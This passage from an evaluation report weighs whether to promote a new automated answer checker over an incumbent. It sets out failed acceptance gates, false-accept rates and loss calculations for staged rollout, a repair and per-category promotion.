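| False-accept rate of at most 2%, using the upper estimate | 4% (140 new-only accepts and up to 100 shared, of 6,000 bad items) | No |
| No unexplained new-only accepts on medication doses | 3 of 12 unexplained | No |
| All 200 pairs of known-answer items passed | 194 passed | No |
| Trial run completed | Not started | No |

The team should not promote the new checker outright. With a loss of 100 for each false accept, 5 for each false reject and 2 for each review, letting the new checker decide alone would give a total loss of 19,000, more than twice the incumbent's 8,800. The incumbent itself only just meets the 2% ceiling, with an upper estimate of 120 false accepts.

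The new checker can move to stage 2, because requiring both checkers to accept an item lowers the cost to 7,000. This also rejects more good items, so the team should treat stage 2 as temporary. Stage 3 would lower the cost to 6,080 if reviewers made no mistakes, but it has to wait until the new checker passes the known-answer items and the team has shown that reviewers are wrong less than about 5.7% of the time.

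A repair could change the decision. Suppose 130 of the 140 bad new-only accepts list several answers, one of them correct, and the six failed known-answer pairs have the same fault. If the developers fix that fault without causing new false rejects, 10 bad new-only accepts remain and the upper estimate falls to 110 of 6,000, or 1.8%. The new checker could then enter stage 4 if it completes the trial run and someone explains the three dose questions. It would cost 6,000 if it decided alone.

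The team could do better by promoting the repaired checker one category at a time. Of the 300 new-only accepts that differ from the key only in their units, 3 are bad. Accepting this category without review costs least if fewer than 2% are bad, but the true share could be as high as 2.6%. A second batch of 300 with 3 bad would lower that upper bound to just under 2%. If the repaired checker then decided these items without review and reviewers judged the other 110 new-only accepts, the total cost would be 5,520.

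Lower stakes would also change the decision. If the loss from a false accept were below about 7.7, as it might be for practice exercises, letting even the unrepaired checker decide would lead to a smaller total loss than reviewing the items that only it accepts. The team would then need to set a higher ceiling before running another evaluation. If the repair made the new checker reject most of the 400 good items that only it had accepted, the team would have little reason to replace the old one.
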